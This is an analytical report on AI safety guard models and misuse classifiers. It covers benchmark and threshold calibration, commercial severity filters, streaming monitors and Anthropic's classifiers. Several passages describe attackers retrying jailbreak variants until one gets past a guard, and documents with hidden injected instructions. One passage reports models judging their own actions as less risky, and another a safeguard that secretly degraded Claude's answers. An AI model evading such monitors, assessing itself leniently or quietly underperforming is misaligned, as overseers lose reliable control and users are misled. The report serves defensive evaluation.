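Ding and colleagues adapted existing guards to each regime. For models that answer "safe" or "unsafe", they chose a probability threshold for each regime on a separate validation set of 400 items, apparently by maximising F1. For BingoGuard, which outputs severity levels, they chose a level. They gave general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and ByteDance's Doubao-1.8 written instructions for each regime. The table gives F1 in percent and includes their own model, FlexGuard.

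| Guard | Prompts: strict | Moderate | Loose | Responses: strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.01 | 75.23 | 67.06 | 69.16 | 81.16 | 79.52 |
| WildGuard | 78.76 | 74.41 | 59.20 | 66.67 | 54.55 | 74.61 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.67 | 54.00 | 56.63 | 66.67 | 70.48 | 69.65 |
| BingoGuard | 81.83 | 72.53 | 68.31 | 74.80 | 78.35 | 76.61 |
| GPT-5 | 70.95 | 77.56 | 71.29 | 74.07 | 81.32 | 76.90 |
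| Doubao-1.8 | 78.07 | 79.90 | 73.80 | 73.53 | 81.15 | 73.72 |
| FlexGuard, fixed cut-offs | 80.63 | 83.60 | 76.63 | 75.81 | 83.22 | 77.03 |
| FlexGuard, tuned cut-offs | 83.99 | 83.08 | 78.26 | 75.81 | 82.68 | 82.38 |

On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 falls from 83.01 in the strict regime to 67.06 in the loose one, a relative drop of 19.2%. Ding and colleagues treat such drops as a sign that guards with binary labels are brittle. But much of this drop could come from F1's dependence on prevalence. A guard with 85% recall and a 20% false-positive rate in both regimes would score 82.9 in the strict regime and 69.4 in the loose one, because the share of harmful items halves. Prevalence cannot explain gaps between guards within a regime, such as FlexGuard's 11-point lead over Qwen3Guard on loose prompts.

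Responses show the opposite pattern. Qwen3Guard does worst in the strict regime, where the higher prevalence of harmful items should help it most. Its score of 69.16 is only 2.5 points better than flagging everything, and no guard in the table scores above 75.81 in that regime. The strict regime adds the mildest items to those counted as harmful, and guards tend to pass them. On BingoGuard's test set, WildGuard flagged 86.0% of level 3 responses, 50.0% of level 2 and 6.5% of level 1.

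Some of those passes come from a different definition of harm rather than poor detection. Yin and colleagues left level 1 responses out of BingoGuard's own safe/unsafe training because including them lowered its results on other test sets. They suggest other policies may count such responses as safe.

### Guards that may have flagged everything

Four of the tuned F1 scores match, to two decimal places, the score from flagging every item. Llama Guard 3 scores 66.67 on both prompts and responses in the strict regime. WildGuard scores 66.67 on responses in the strict regime and 54.55 on responses in the moderate regime. Tuning may have pushed some thresholds low enough to flag every item, but this is an inference, as Ding and colleagues do not comment on the matches.

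Llama Guard 3 fits the inference well. Its printed verdicts gave an F1 of 48.28 on strict prompts, probably because it passed most of the mild harms. If its scores barely separate mild harms from benign items, F1 can be highest with the threshold at the bottom of the scale, where recall is 100% and precision is 50%. Tuning the threshold to that point would raise F1 by 18 points, but the guard would refuse every user.

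WildGuard's results are harder to explain. Before tuning, its F1 on moderate responses was 77.54, so a threshold of 0.5 was far better than the one the tuning chose. Maximising F1 would not have chosen that threshold if the validation set had resembled the test set, which suggests that the validation set was unrepresentative or that there was a mistake in the procedure. WildGuard's F1 of 66.67 on strict responses may be a coincidence, since it was the same before tuning, when the model was clearly not flagging everything.

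Tuning also hurt BingoGuard, whose score on moderate prompts fell from 79.07 to 72.53. The tuned baselines are therefore a weaker comparison for FlexGuard than they might have been. This is a reason for operators to check the false-positive rate of any threshold that maximises F1 before using it.

The general-purpose models were also at a disadvantage. The instructions that Ding and colleagues print use the same decision rule for prompts in the strict and moderate regimes, and the same rule for responses in the moderate and loose ones. GPT-5 could hardly change its strictness when its instructions stayed the same, so these results are weak evidence of how well a written policy can set strictness.

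### How FlexGuard learned a severity score

FlexGuard is Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to write out its reasoning and then give a risk category and a whole number from 0 to 100. The number is meant to represent severity, so an operator who lowers the threshold should catch milder content.

Training such a model requires examples with severity scores, but most public datasets have only "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Ding and colleagues therefore used an LLM judge to score the training data of Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix. Their rubric divides the scale into five bands of 20 points, one for each tier. The judge starts from a base score for the band (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90) and adjusts it for details such as how clear the intent is and how much of the text concerns the harmful theme. They chose Doubao-1.6-Pro from three candidate judges because it agreed with human annotators most often.

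The judge sometimes contradicted the dataset's own label, for instance by giving a low score to an item labelled unsafe. A rescaling step removes the contradiction:

new score = a + (judge's score / 100) × (b − a)

For items labelled safe, a is 0 and b is 40; for items labelled unsafe, a is 40 and b is 100. A judge's score of 30 thus becomes 12 for a safe item and 58 for an unsafe one. This step raised the judge's agreement with people from 69.9% to 72.1% on prompts and from 63.2% to 65.1% on responses.

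Ding and colleagues call this step calibration, but it does not match scores to observed frequencies. It sets the datasets' own boundary between safe and unsafe at 40 on the scale. An item that the judge put in the low tier moves down to the benign band if it was labeled safe in the dataset, which may make the model less sensitive to mild harms.

The model first learned to imitate the judge's reasoning and the rescaled scores. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model generated eight answers to each item and learned from their rewards. A correct category earned 1 point and a wrong one cost 1 point. The reward for the score was

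2 − 4 × |predicted score − target score| / largest possible error

If the target is 80, the largest possible error is 80. A prediction of 70 receives a reward of 1.5, a prediction of 40 receives 0, and a prediction of 0 receives −2. Unlike a right-or-wrong reward, this gives the model credit for coming close.

To see which parts of the training mattered, Ding and colleagues trained several variants. The table shows their average F1 over the three regimes.

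| Training | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" and "unsafe" labels only | 64.31 | 64.60 |
| Random scores, high for unsafe items and low for safe ones | 64.55 | 58.52 |
| Judge's rubric scores | 66.96 | 75.28 |
| Judge's rubric scores, rescaled | 77.85 | 77.67 |
| Reinforcement learning with the category reward only | 69.69 | 65.75 |
| Reinforcement learning with both rewards (FlexGuard) | 81.78 | 80.29 |

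The average of 66.96 must be a misprint, because it is lower than the 73.14 the paper reports for the same variant in its worst regime. On responses, the largest gain came from the judge's scores. A 0 to 100 scale without real information about severity was no better than binary labels on prompts, and worse on responses. Reinforcement learning helped only when the reward included the score. With the category reward alone, the model scored 8 points lower on prompts and 12 points lower on responses than with the rescaled scores.

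### Fixed cut-offs, tuned cut-offs and the size of the lead

An operator can take FlexGuard's cut-offs of 20 (strict), 40 (moderate) and 60 (loose) straight from the rubric. This needs no labelled data and gave an average F1 of 80.29 on prompts and 78.69 on responses. Tuning the cut-offs on the validation set raised the averages to 81.78 and 80.29. Most of the gain on responses came from the loose regime, while F1 in the moderate regime fell by about half a point on both prompts and responses. The fixed cut-offs are a reasonable start for an operator who accepts the rubric and has no labelled examples yet.

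Ding and colleagues report that the tuned model beat Doubao-1.8 by 5.85% on prompts and GPT-5 by 9.64% on responses. The first figure matches the relative difference between the two models' scores (81.78 and 77.26). The second doesn't match, because the tuned model's 80.29 is only 3.7% higher than GPT-5's 77.43. GPT-5 also wasn't the strongest rival on responses, since Qwen3Guard averaged 77.83 in its loose mode without any tuning.

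FlexGuard also had an advantage because it learned FlexBench's definition of severity, while its rivals had learned others. Ding and colleagues used the same annotation instructions to label FlexBench and to score FlexGuard's training data. The same LLM may even have done both, since the paper reports identical agreement rates for the two tasks.

FlexGuard loses most of its lead on public test sets with their original labels. It averaged 84.02 on prompts, the same as Qwen3Guard in its loose mode and slightly below BingoGuard's 84.36. On responses, it led Qwen3Guard by 0.7 points. An operator whose idea of severity differs from the rubric's should expect results closer to these.

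FlexBench and the training data are in English, so the results may not hold in other languages. The training scores come from a judge that disagreed with people on more than a quarter of prompts and a third of responses, even after rescaling. Ding and colleagues also report only F1, so it is unclear how much harm FlexGuard would catch under a 1% cap on false positives.

Small differences between two scores probably mean little. In the paper's worked example, FlexGuard adds 80, 8, 3 and 3 to give a response that describes torture methods a score of 94, but the rubric's base score for that band is 90.

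### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard gives operators a coarser control by adding a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. Operators can treat it as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The team built the "controversial" label from disagreements between models. It had noticed that a guard trained on more safe examples becomes more permissive, so it split the training data in half and trained models on each half, some with extra safe examples and some with extra unsafe ones. The models trained on one half then labelled the other, and the items they disagreed on became "controversial". This procedure finds borderline items, which are not necessarily mild, although the report describes the three labels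 as severity levels.

The third label helps the guard fit different policies. On Aegis, a test set with strict labels, the 8B model has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, whose labels are more permissive, it has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. A 4B version trained without the third label scored between the two modes on both sets.

The reported average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode's score on each test set. Each mode on its own averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older guard. To benefit from the choice of modes, an operator has to find out which one suits its own policy, which takes some labelled examples.

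The effect of switching modes also varies by language. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, moving from strict to loose lowers F1 from 92.1 to 74.8 in English. Across 30 of the other languages, the average falls from 83.9 to 43.9. A service that tests loose mode only in English could badly underestimate how much it will miss in other languages.

FlexBench lets us compare switching between strict and loose modes with tuning a threshold. On prompts, strict mode scored 82.55 in the strict regime and loose mode scored 66.74 in the loose regime, both within half a point of the scores with tuned thresholds. In the moderate regime, which has no matching mode, the better of the two scored 71.36, compared with 75.23 with tuning.

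On responses, loose mode had a higher F1 than strict mode in all three regimes, including the strict one (70.59 against 68.97). Flagging extra items lowers F1 only if the share that is harmful is less than half the current F1, so at most about 35% of the responses labelled "controversial" were harmful, even by FlexBench's strictest definition. Flagging those responses in strict mode therefore mostly added false refusals.

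### Severity settings in commercial services

Microsoft's Azure service lets customers set strictness by severity. Its filters rate content as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety*, the rating indicates how severe the consequences of showing the content would be. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* explains that the system blocks content rated medium or high by default. Customers can change the setting for each category, and separately for prompts and responses, but they need approval to turn the filters off.

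The setting names are easy to misread, so operators should go by what each setting blocks. A threshold of "low" blocks low, medium and high content, and that guide correctly calls this the strictest configuration. Microsoft's page on severity levels describes the same threshold as the least restrictive. Its set-up guide advises customers to start restrictive by choosing higher severity thresholds, which would block the least.

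Microsoft, rather than the operator, decides what belongs in each level, so changing the threshold can't separate different kinds of content within a level. In the violence category, the medium level includes both historical references to genocide that don't endorse it and instructions for carrying out a violent act. A history-teaching service that raises its threshold to allow the first will also allow the second. In the self-harm category, the low level includes both people describing their own self-harm and seeking professional help, and instructions for drastic and unhealthy weight loss. The default setting allows all of this and the strictest blocks all of it, so an operator who wants to allow one and block the other needs a different risk definition.

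An operator can estimate the effect of a stricter setting before switching to it. Azure can return severity ratings for content it does not block, so a service on the default setting can log the items rated low severity and have someone check how many are harmless.

Google's cloud platform gives one score for the probability of harm and another for its severity, according to its guide *Safety and content filters*. Each score is between 0 and 1 and falls into one of four levels. In the guide's example of a blocked response, dangerous content has a probability of 0.95 (high) and a severity of 0.43 (medium).

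An operator with both numbers and calibrated probabilities could apply the cost rule separately at each severity. The probability threshold would be 0.5 for a mild harm that is as bad to miss as one false refusal, and about 0.01 for a grave harm that is as bad to miss as 100 false refusals. The guard would then block a possible bomb recipe even at a low probability of harm, but a possible insult only when harm was more likely than not.

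Google's built-in settings work differently. By default, its API blocks content if either score reaches the chosen level, while the web console's settings use probability alone. Under both methods, even the loosest blocking setting stops a mild insult if the filter is confident it is harassment. To let clear but mild content through, an operator needs the raw scores without automatic blocking, an option Google does not offer to all customers.

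## Thresholds with a statistical limit on missed harm

A threshold that misses 1% of the harmful examples in a calibration set may miss 3% of the harmful items in live traffic because the set happened to contain easy examples. The tuned thresholds described so far have no margin for this kind of luck, but some statistical methods add one. The operator chooses the highest error rate it will accept, and the method returns a threshold with a mathematical guarantee about errors on future items. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies two such methods to monitors that check a model's output while the model is producing it.

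The monitor works in steps, which may be words, lines of reasoning or turns of a conversation. After each step, a second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the output so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below the threshold. This is the same as raising an alarm when the highest risk score so far, defined as one minus the probability, crosses a cut-off. An operator who sets the threshold on single messages and then applies it after every turn of a long conversation will get more false positives than planned, because each turn is another chance for a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this by calibrating the threshold on whole sequences.

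### Limiting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced a method that needs only a score from the model. To keep the share of harmful items missed at or below a limit ε, the operator takes these steps:

1. Collect n harmful examples that played no part in training the guard model, and score them.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the number k of examples that score below it.
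3. Keep the thresholds for which (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.
4. Use the highest of these, because it refuses the fewest harmless items.

With 500 harmful examples and a 5% limit, k can be at most 24, so the threshold is the 25th-lowest score. The added 1s in the formula represent the next harmful item, treated as a miss. If that item comes from the same distribution as the other 500, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 501. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore 25/501, just under 5%.

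This 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. In this example, the true miss rate would exceed 5% for about 47% of those sets. Ordinary tuning, which takes the highest threshold that misses at most 5% of the examples, would allow 25 misses instead of 24. With this many examples, conformal risk control therefore sets nearly the same threshold as ordinary tuning, with almost no change in false refusals or missed harm.

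### Limiting the error with a chosen probability

An operator who wants assurance about the threshold actually in use needs a confidence bound. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, gave the general procedure. The operator scores the examples and counts the misses as before, then computes for each threshold the highest true miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the count. For yes/no outcomes they recommend the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound:

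bound = the largest rate r at which k or fewer misses in n examples would have a probability of at least δ

The operator uses the highest threshold whose bound is within the limit. With δ = 0.05, at most 5% of calibration sets lead to a threshold whose true miss rate is over the limit. For the 500 examples and the 5% limit, the method allows 16 misses instead of 24. This lowers the threshold from the 25th-lowest score to the 17th-lowest, so the guard model refuses more harmless requests.

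Trying many options on the same examples normally requires a further correction, because an option may pass by luck. Thresholds don't need it, since the miss rate can only rise as the threshold rises, but prompts have no such order. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) chose among 20 system prompts that turn a general-purpose model into a guard, and divided δ by 20 to correct for the choice. One of their datasets had 149 malicious examples for this purpose. At a 10% limit and 90% confidence, a single prompt fixed in advance could miss up to nine of them and still pass, but each of the 20 candidates could miss only five. No candidate passed with either of the two models they tried. An operator who compares several wordings of a risk definition on one calibration set needs the same correction.

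### How many harmful examples this takes

If the guard model misses nothing in the calibration set, conformal risk control with a 1% limit requires 1 / (n + 1) ≤ 0.01, so n must be at least 99. The confidence bound requires that a guard with a true miss rate of 1% would have at most a 5% chance of missing nothing, so 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05 and n must be at least 299. Each miss the operator wants to allow raises both minimums.

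| Misses allowed in the calibration set | Examples for a 1% average limit | Examples for a 1% limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 | 199 | 473 |
| 3 | 399 | 773 |

At the minimum size, the threshold again depends on the single lowest-scoring harmful example. A larger set lets the operator disregard a few oddly scored examples. The number of examples needed also depends on the statistical bound. Hoeffding's, the simplest textbook bound, would need 14,979 examples with no misses to support the same 1% limit.

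All of these examples must be harmful, and harmful examples are scarce. If 0.5% of traffic is harmful, an operator has to label about 60,000 randomly chosen requests to find 299. Shortcuts tend to make the sample unrepresentative. Labelling only the requests that the guard model scores highly leaves out the harms it misses, and attacks written by a company's own testers may not resemble real ones.

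Limits on false positives avoid this problem. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) sets such limits for models that screen e-mail and recommends using at least 1,000 legitimate messages. It also reports that meeting a limit can lower recall when a model gives few distinct scores. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11. Ordinary tuning for a 1% false-positive rate produced 4.0% on new e-mails, while the conformal threshold produced 0.8% but cut recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, which gave ten distinct scores, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. So many e-mails had the same score that the only way to meet the limit was to stop flagging a large group of them at once.

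### What the monitors caught

Schirmer and colleagues tested the two methods on three datasets.

| Dataset | What counts as unsafe | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of mathematical problems | A wrong final answer | A Qwen model that rates each step of a solution |
| Anthropic's red-teaming conversations | A successful attack on the model | Llama Guard, run after each turn |
| FineHarm, single exchanges | A harmful response | A small Qwen model fine-tuned on FineHarm, run after each token |

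Their main experiments limited false alarms rather than missed harm. The baseline was *E-valuator* (2025), a more elaborate method that trains a separate estimator for each step. It estimates how many times more probable the scores so far are for a failing output than for a successful one, and raises an alarm when this ratio passes a cut-off. One version takes the cut-off from theory (20 for a 5% limit on false alarms), and another sets it on held-out data.

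Both simple methods kept false alarms within the limit on every dataset. E-valuator with the theoretical cut-off exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on solutions by Mistral 7B, which solved only 26% of the problems. On MATH, the simple methods flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, well before E-valuator did. An alarm halfway through counts as a catch, but a user reading along may already have seen half of a harmful answer.

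The share of unsafe outputs caught depended mostly on the verifier. It was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained on similar data. On the red-teaming conversations, the monitors caught less than 80% of the successful attacks, even though they met their limits on false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the maths verifier with Mistral's own token probabilities, which required no extra computation, at limits from 5% to 50%. At a limit of about 30%, this reduced the share of wrong solutions caught from over 90% to about half.

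Schirmer and colleagues tested a limit on missed errors only on MATH. Both methods met it, but a low limit caused many false alarms, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems and had more false alarms than Mistral. The researchers link this difference to Claude's larger share of correct answers, but that can't be a direct cause, because the false-alarm rate is calculated only over correct answers. Two more likely explanations are that Claude made fewer mistakes to calibrate on, which requires a larger margin, and that its mistakes were harder to spot.

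Jawad and colleagues later tested limits on missed attacks for models used as guards. One of their methods repeatedly rewrites the prompt and corrects for having learned from earlier checks. With GPT-5.4 mini screening documents for hidden instructions, a 10% limit gave a prompt that missed 1% of the attacks in the test set and blocked 22% of the harmless documents. A 30% limit gave one that missed 18% and blocked 11%. They also redrew the data 50 times with GPT-4o mini and a 20% limit. The method found an acceptable prompt in 49 draws, and all 49 met the limit on test data, with an average miss rate of 9%. The guarantee held, but the prompts were stricter than the operator had asked for and so blocked more harmless documents. These limits are also far looser than 1%.

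### A share of harmful items or a share of all actions

To interpret a limit of 1%, an operator needs to know what it is a percentage of. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. A guard model scores each action that the agent proposes, and the phone executes those that score at or below the threshold. The limit applies to harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions, which equals the prevalence of harmful actions multiplied by the miss rate.

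If 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful, a guard that blocks nothing misses every harmful action but still meets a 1% limit on missed harms as a share of all actions. To hold the miss rate among harmful actions to 1%, the operator would need to lower that limit to 0.005%. Conformal risk control needs at least 19,999 calibration actions to certify the lower limit, and about 100 of those would be harmful. The operator therefore still needs harmful examples when the limit applies to all actions.

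CORA's own results show that meeting such a limit is weak evidence that a guard works. In a test on 1,075 proposed actions with a 5% limit, the phone executed 967, of which 26 were harmful. That is 2.4% of all proposed actions, well within the limit, but it doesn't show what share of the harmful actions the guard stopped. On a set of 150 harmful tasks, agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 3 and AutoGLM would have met a 5% limit with no guard, because they executed harmful actions in fewer than 4% of steps. The rate with CORA was 4.4%, though CORA also executed 80% of steps overall, compared with 38% to 44% for the unguarded agents.

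A limit on missed harms as a share of all actions suits an operator who wants to cap total harm and knows how common attacks are. But attackers can attack more often, and the harm that gets through then rises in proportion. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a limit calculated only on attacked items does not depend on how common attacks are. For a guard model, that is a limit on the miss rate, or equivalently a minimum recall.

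### When live traffic differs from the calibration set

The guarantees hold only if the calibration examples and the live items are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, so only chance decides which items end up in the calibration set. The confidence bound requires the slightly stronger condition that all items are independent draws from the same source.

This condition fails when requests cover new topics. If a guard model was calibrated on requests about weapons, the guarantee doesn't cover the medical questions users ask after the product adds a health feature. Bista and colleagues saw a mild case of this problem when they set a 1% false-positive limit using legitimate e-mails from one archive and tested it on another. Their fine-tuned classifier had a false-positive rate of 2.1% on the second archive.

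Attackers can deliberately get around a statistical limit on missed harm by making many attempts and keeping whatever gets through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 63% of the time. Jawad and colleagues gave a simulated attacker up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks. At least one variant got through for 80% of the attacks when the guard prompts came from two ordinary optimisers, compared with at most 7% for a guard prompt certified at a 10% limit. This result is encouraging, but the guarantee does not cover repeated attempts, and the attacker used a fixed list of variants without adapting them to the guard.

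Rewording the risk definition or replacing the guard model violates the condition even when the traffic stays the same, because the old count of misses was measured on a different guard.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often limits fail with and without a guarantee. They tested systems that detect AI-generated images or identify faulty machines by sound, not guard models. The systems could decline to answer when confidence was low. The limit applied to the share of errors among accepted inputs, which for a guard model would be the share of passed items that are harmful.

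Thresholds tuned the ordinary way on 200 simulated calibration examples exceeded a 5% limit on missed harm in 49% to 73% of trials. Thresholds set with exact binomial bounds almost never exceeded the limit when the calibration and test data came from the same mixture. When the simulated test data came from groups absent from calibration, thresholds with valid bounds exceeded their limits in 9% to 30% of trials, although the chosen confidence level allowed only 10%.

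The overruns came from a few hard groups. On real images with a 20% limit, the exact bound never failed when the test set included at most one of the three hardest-to-detect image generators, and always failed when it included all three. The percentages may not carry over to guard models, but a calibration set dominated by easy harms can probably also hide a category that the guard handles badly.

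### Recalibration, separate limits and human review

The direct remedy is to recalibrate on fresh examples. Bista and colleagues advise doing this after any change to the model or its prompt, and freezing the new version before collecting scores from it. Recalibration restores the limit but doesn't improve the detector, so the system can end up blocking much more harmless content. Rahman and colleagues studied detectors that check each field of an agent's tool call, such as the recipient of a payment, for signs that an attacker has changed it. When attacks changed so that the detector could no longer match their exact text, the old threshold gave an average miss rate of 4.8%, above the 2% limit. Recalibration brought the rate below 0.1%, but the system then blocked or altered 84% of the harmless fields.

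Feng and colleagues suggest instead weighting the calibration examples so that each app counts in proportion to its share of live use. This helps when the mix of familiar apps changes, but not with kinds of attack that are missing from the calibration set.

Separate limits for each group prevent good results in a common, easy category from obscuring failures in a rare one. In the data that Rahman and colleagues used, fields that determine where an action goes made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on the total could allow failures in about 8% of those fields. In one benchmark, a system with a 10% overall limit failed on 2.9% of all fields, yet it let through every attacked field of this type.

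However, every group needs its own examples. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 fields containing credentials in any calibration set, far too few for a 1% limit, so they pooled these with other high-risk fields. The pooled guarantee does not cover credentials on their own. Zhou and Wang applied the strictest of several group thresholds to every input. In the simulation with unseen groups, this reduced the share of trials that exceeded a 10% limit from 27% to 1%, but the share of inputs the system accepted fell from 62% to 2%.

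With human review, a system can keep a strict limit on missed harm without refusing every doubtful request. Bista and colleagues sort e-mails into four tiers: automatic clearance, review by an analyst, review by a specialist, and automatic blocking. They limit the share of legitimate mail that reaches each tier or a stricter one. CORA passes rejected actions to another model, which can ask the user to confirm, send the agent back to reconsider, or stop the task.

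A guard model can do the same with two thresholds. In the earlier invented example of 100,000 requests, the service could block everything at or above threshold B, pass everything below threshold A, and send the 4,605 requests in between to reviewers. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the service would miss 50 harmful requests, as at A, and refuse 495 harmless ones, as at B. A calibrated limit on missed harm at A would cover only the requests that pass without review, so the operator would have to measure the reviewers' mistakes separately.

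## Anthropic's misuse classifiers for Claude

Anthropic runs guard models, which it calls classifiers, over millions of conversations with Claude, and has published error rates for several of these classifiers. Each one is a Claude model prompted or fine-tuned to look for a particular kind of harm. Depending on the system, a flag may stop the answer, pass the request to an older model, change how Claude interprets the prompt, or mark the conversation for later review. How many false positives Anthropic can accept depends largely on which of these happens.

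### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025 to stop jailbreaks that extract help with weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what the classifiers should permit, such as a recipe for mustard, and what they should forbid, such as a recipe for mustard gas. Anthropic trains the classifiers on prompts and answers that a language model writes to illustrate these rules. To change the risk definition, the company rewrites the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers, which takes longer than editing a prompt.

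The first tests of the classifiers produced "impractically high refusal rates", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system*. With a later version, Claude refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The refusal rate on real Claude.ai traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests, though a few of these may have been correct. Compute use rose by 23.7%.

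A classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons followed in 2025. Anthropic tested it on synthetic exchanges, where it caught almost 95% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Finding no false positives in a test doesn't show that the true rate is very low. Even a test with no false positives among 299 harmless exchanges would rule out only rates above 1%, at 95% confidence, and 1% is still high when harmful exchanges are so rare.

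### Self-assessment

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude itself judges each conversation. After every reply, the system appends a short instruction asking Claude for a safety assessment. The user sees neither the instruction nor the assessment. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation.

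The method adds little computation because the server still holds the intermediate results from Claude's reading of the conversation in memory (the KV cache), so it computes only the instruction and a few words of output. A separate guard model would have to process the whole text again. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), put the extra computation at under 2%.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones among them.

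Larger models detect more violations. 凤凰网 reported a comparison of four model sizes at the same 1% rate, in which the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. The 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, so the two tests probably used different conversations or labels.

According to the same article, Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments, which the models in training learned to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded a valid format, the correct verdict, category and subcategory, a correct record of whether Claude had refused, and a priority score close to Mythos Preview's. When Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category hardly fell. General knowledge of fraud apparently lets a model recognise it as a violation with few training examples.

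Models often rate an action as less risky when they have just taken it than when they see it in a fresh conversation. Training on another model's assessments may reduce this leniency, but a high agreement rate does not show that it is gone.

### Agreement is not recall

The 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. In an invented sample with 1,000 harmful conversations, the stronger classifier flags 900 of them and 300 harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 78% of these 1,200, or 936. Depending on which ones it skips, between 636 and 900 of the 936 are harmful. If it finds none of the 100 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed, its true recall is between 64% and 90%. If it finds all 100, its recall could be as high as 100%.

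The false-positive rate has the same problem. If Anthropic also uses the stronger classifier's verdicts to determine which conversations are harmless, any harm that only self-assessment catches counts as a false positive. This is a real possibility because Zhang and colleagues reported that self-assessment had revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. To measure true recall, Anthropic would need people to label a large random sample that includes conversations neither classifier flagged.

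### Why a review can tolerate a 1% rate

A 1% false-positive rate on a million harmless conversations produces 10,000 false flags. If the same traffic contains 1,000 harmful conversations, and self-assessment catches 780 of them, about 7% of the flags are correct. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flag would need 359 hours to read them all.

This system can work well for flagging conversations for review, because users notice nothing and staff can start with the highest priority scores and stop when they run out of time. It would be a poor way to block responses, because 10,000 people would lose an answer they were entitled to.

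If a missed harm is 30 times as bad as a false refusal, as before, the cost rule gives a threshold for blocking of about 0.03. Suppose that a false flag for review is only a hundredth as bad as a false refusal, and that review prevents only a tenth of the harm because it comes too late to stop the first harmful answer. The threshold for review is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 3), or about 0.003, roughly a tenth of the threshold for blocking.

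Anthropic's system also groups each day's flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team, according to 凤凰网, so a single false flag matters less. At a 1% false-flag rate, an honest customer with 100 conversations a day would average one false flag a day and, if the errors were independent, would get five or more on only 0.3% of days. But the errors often won't be independent. A toxicology teacher's conversations resemble one another, so a classifier that misjudges one will probably misjudge many. A large customer will also collect many false flags through volume alone, so the share of its conversations that are flagged is more informative than the count.

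In one investigation, self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

The method did poorly as a live block. In a test 凤凰网 described, blocking on self-assessment lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers can see at once when an attempt is blocked, but not when it is silently flagged. Recall measured on ordinary misuse is therefore a poor predictor of how well a classifier will block people who are testing it.

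Review reduces privacy and requires somebody to keep the conversations. Anthropic has agreed with some business customers to retain nothing. For them, it began a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in November 2026. According to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026), the system looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversation data stays in the customer's own cloud.

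The number of flags a review should produce depends on who will read them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described a review Anthropic ran after its own controls failed. About 50,000 contractors had used Claude through an internal setting that turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check what they had written in about 133 million exchanges. The review flagged 1,197 transcripts, and staff read 92. A 1% false-positive rate would have produced 1.33 million false flags. Nine flagged transcripts per million exchanges is a manageable workload, but the count doesn't show how many harmful exchanges the review missed.

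### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

The launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 led to a public dispute over how Anthropic handles flagged requests. In the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, Anthropic disclosed that it would detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and make Claude less effective on them without notifying the user.

After an outcry from researchers and developers, Anthropic made the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Flagged requests then went openly to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, dated the change to 11 June and added that programs calling Claude through the API also received a code marking the refusal. In the same statement, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers to respond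 to new threats.

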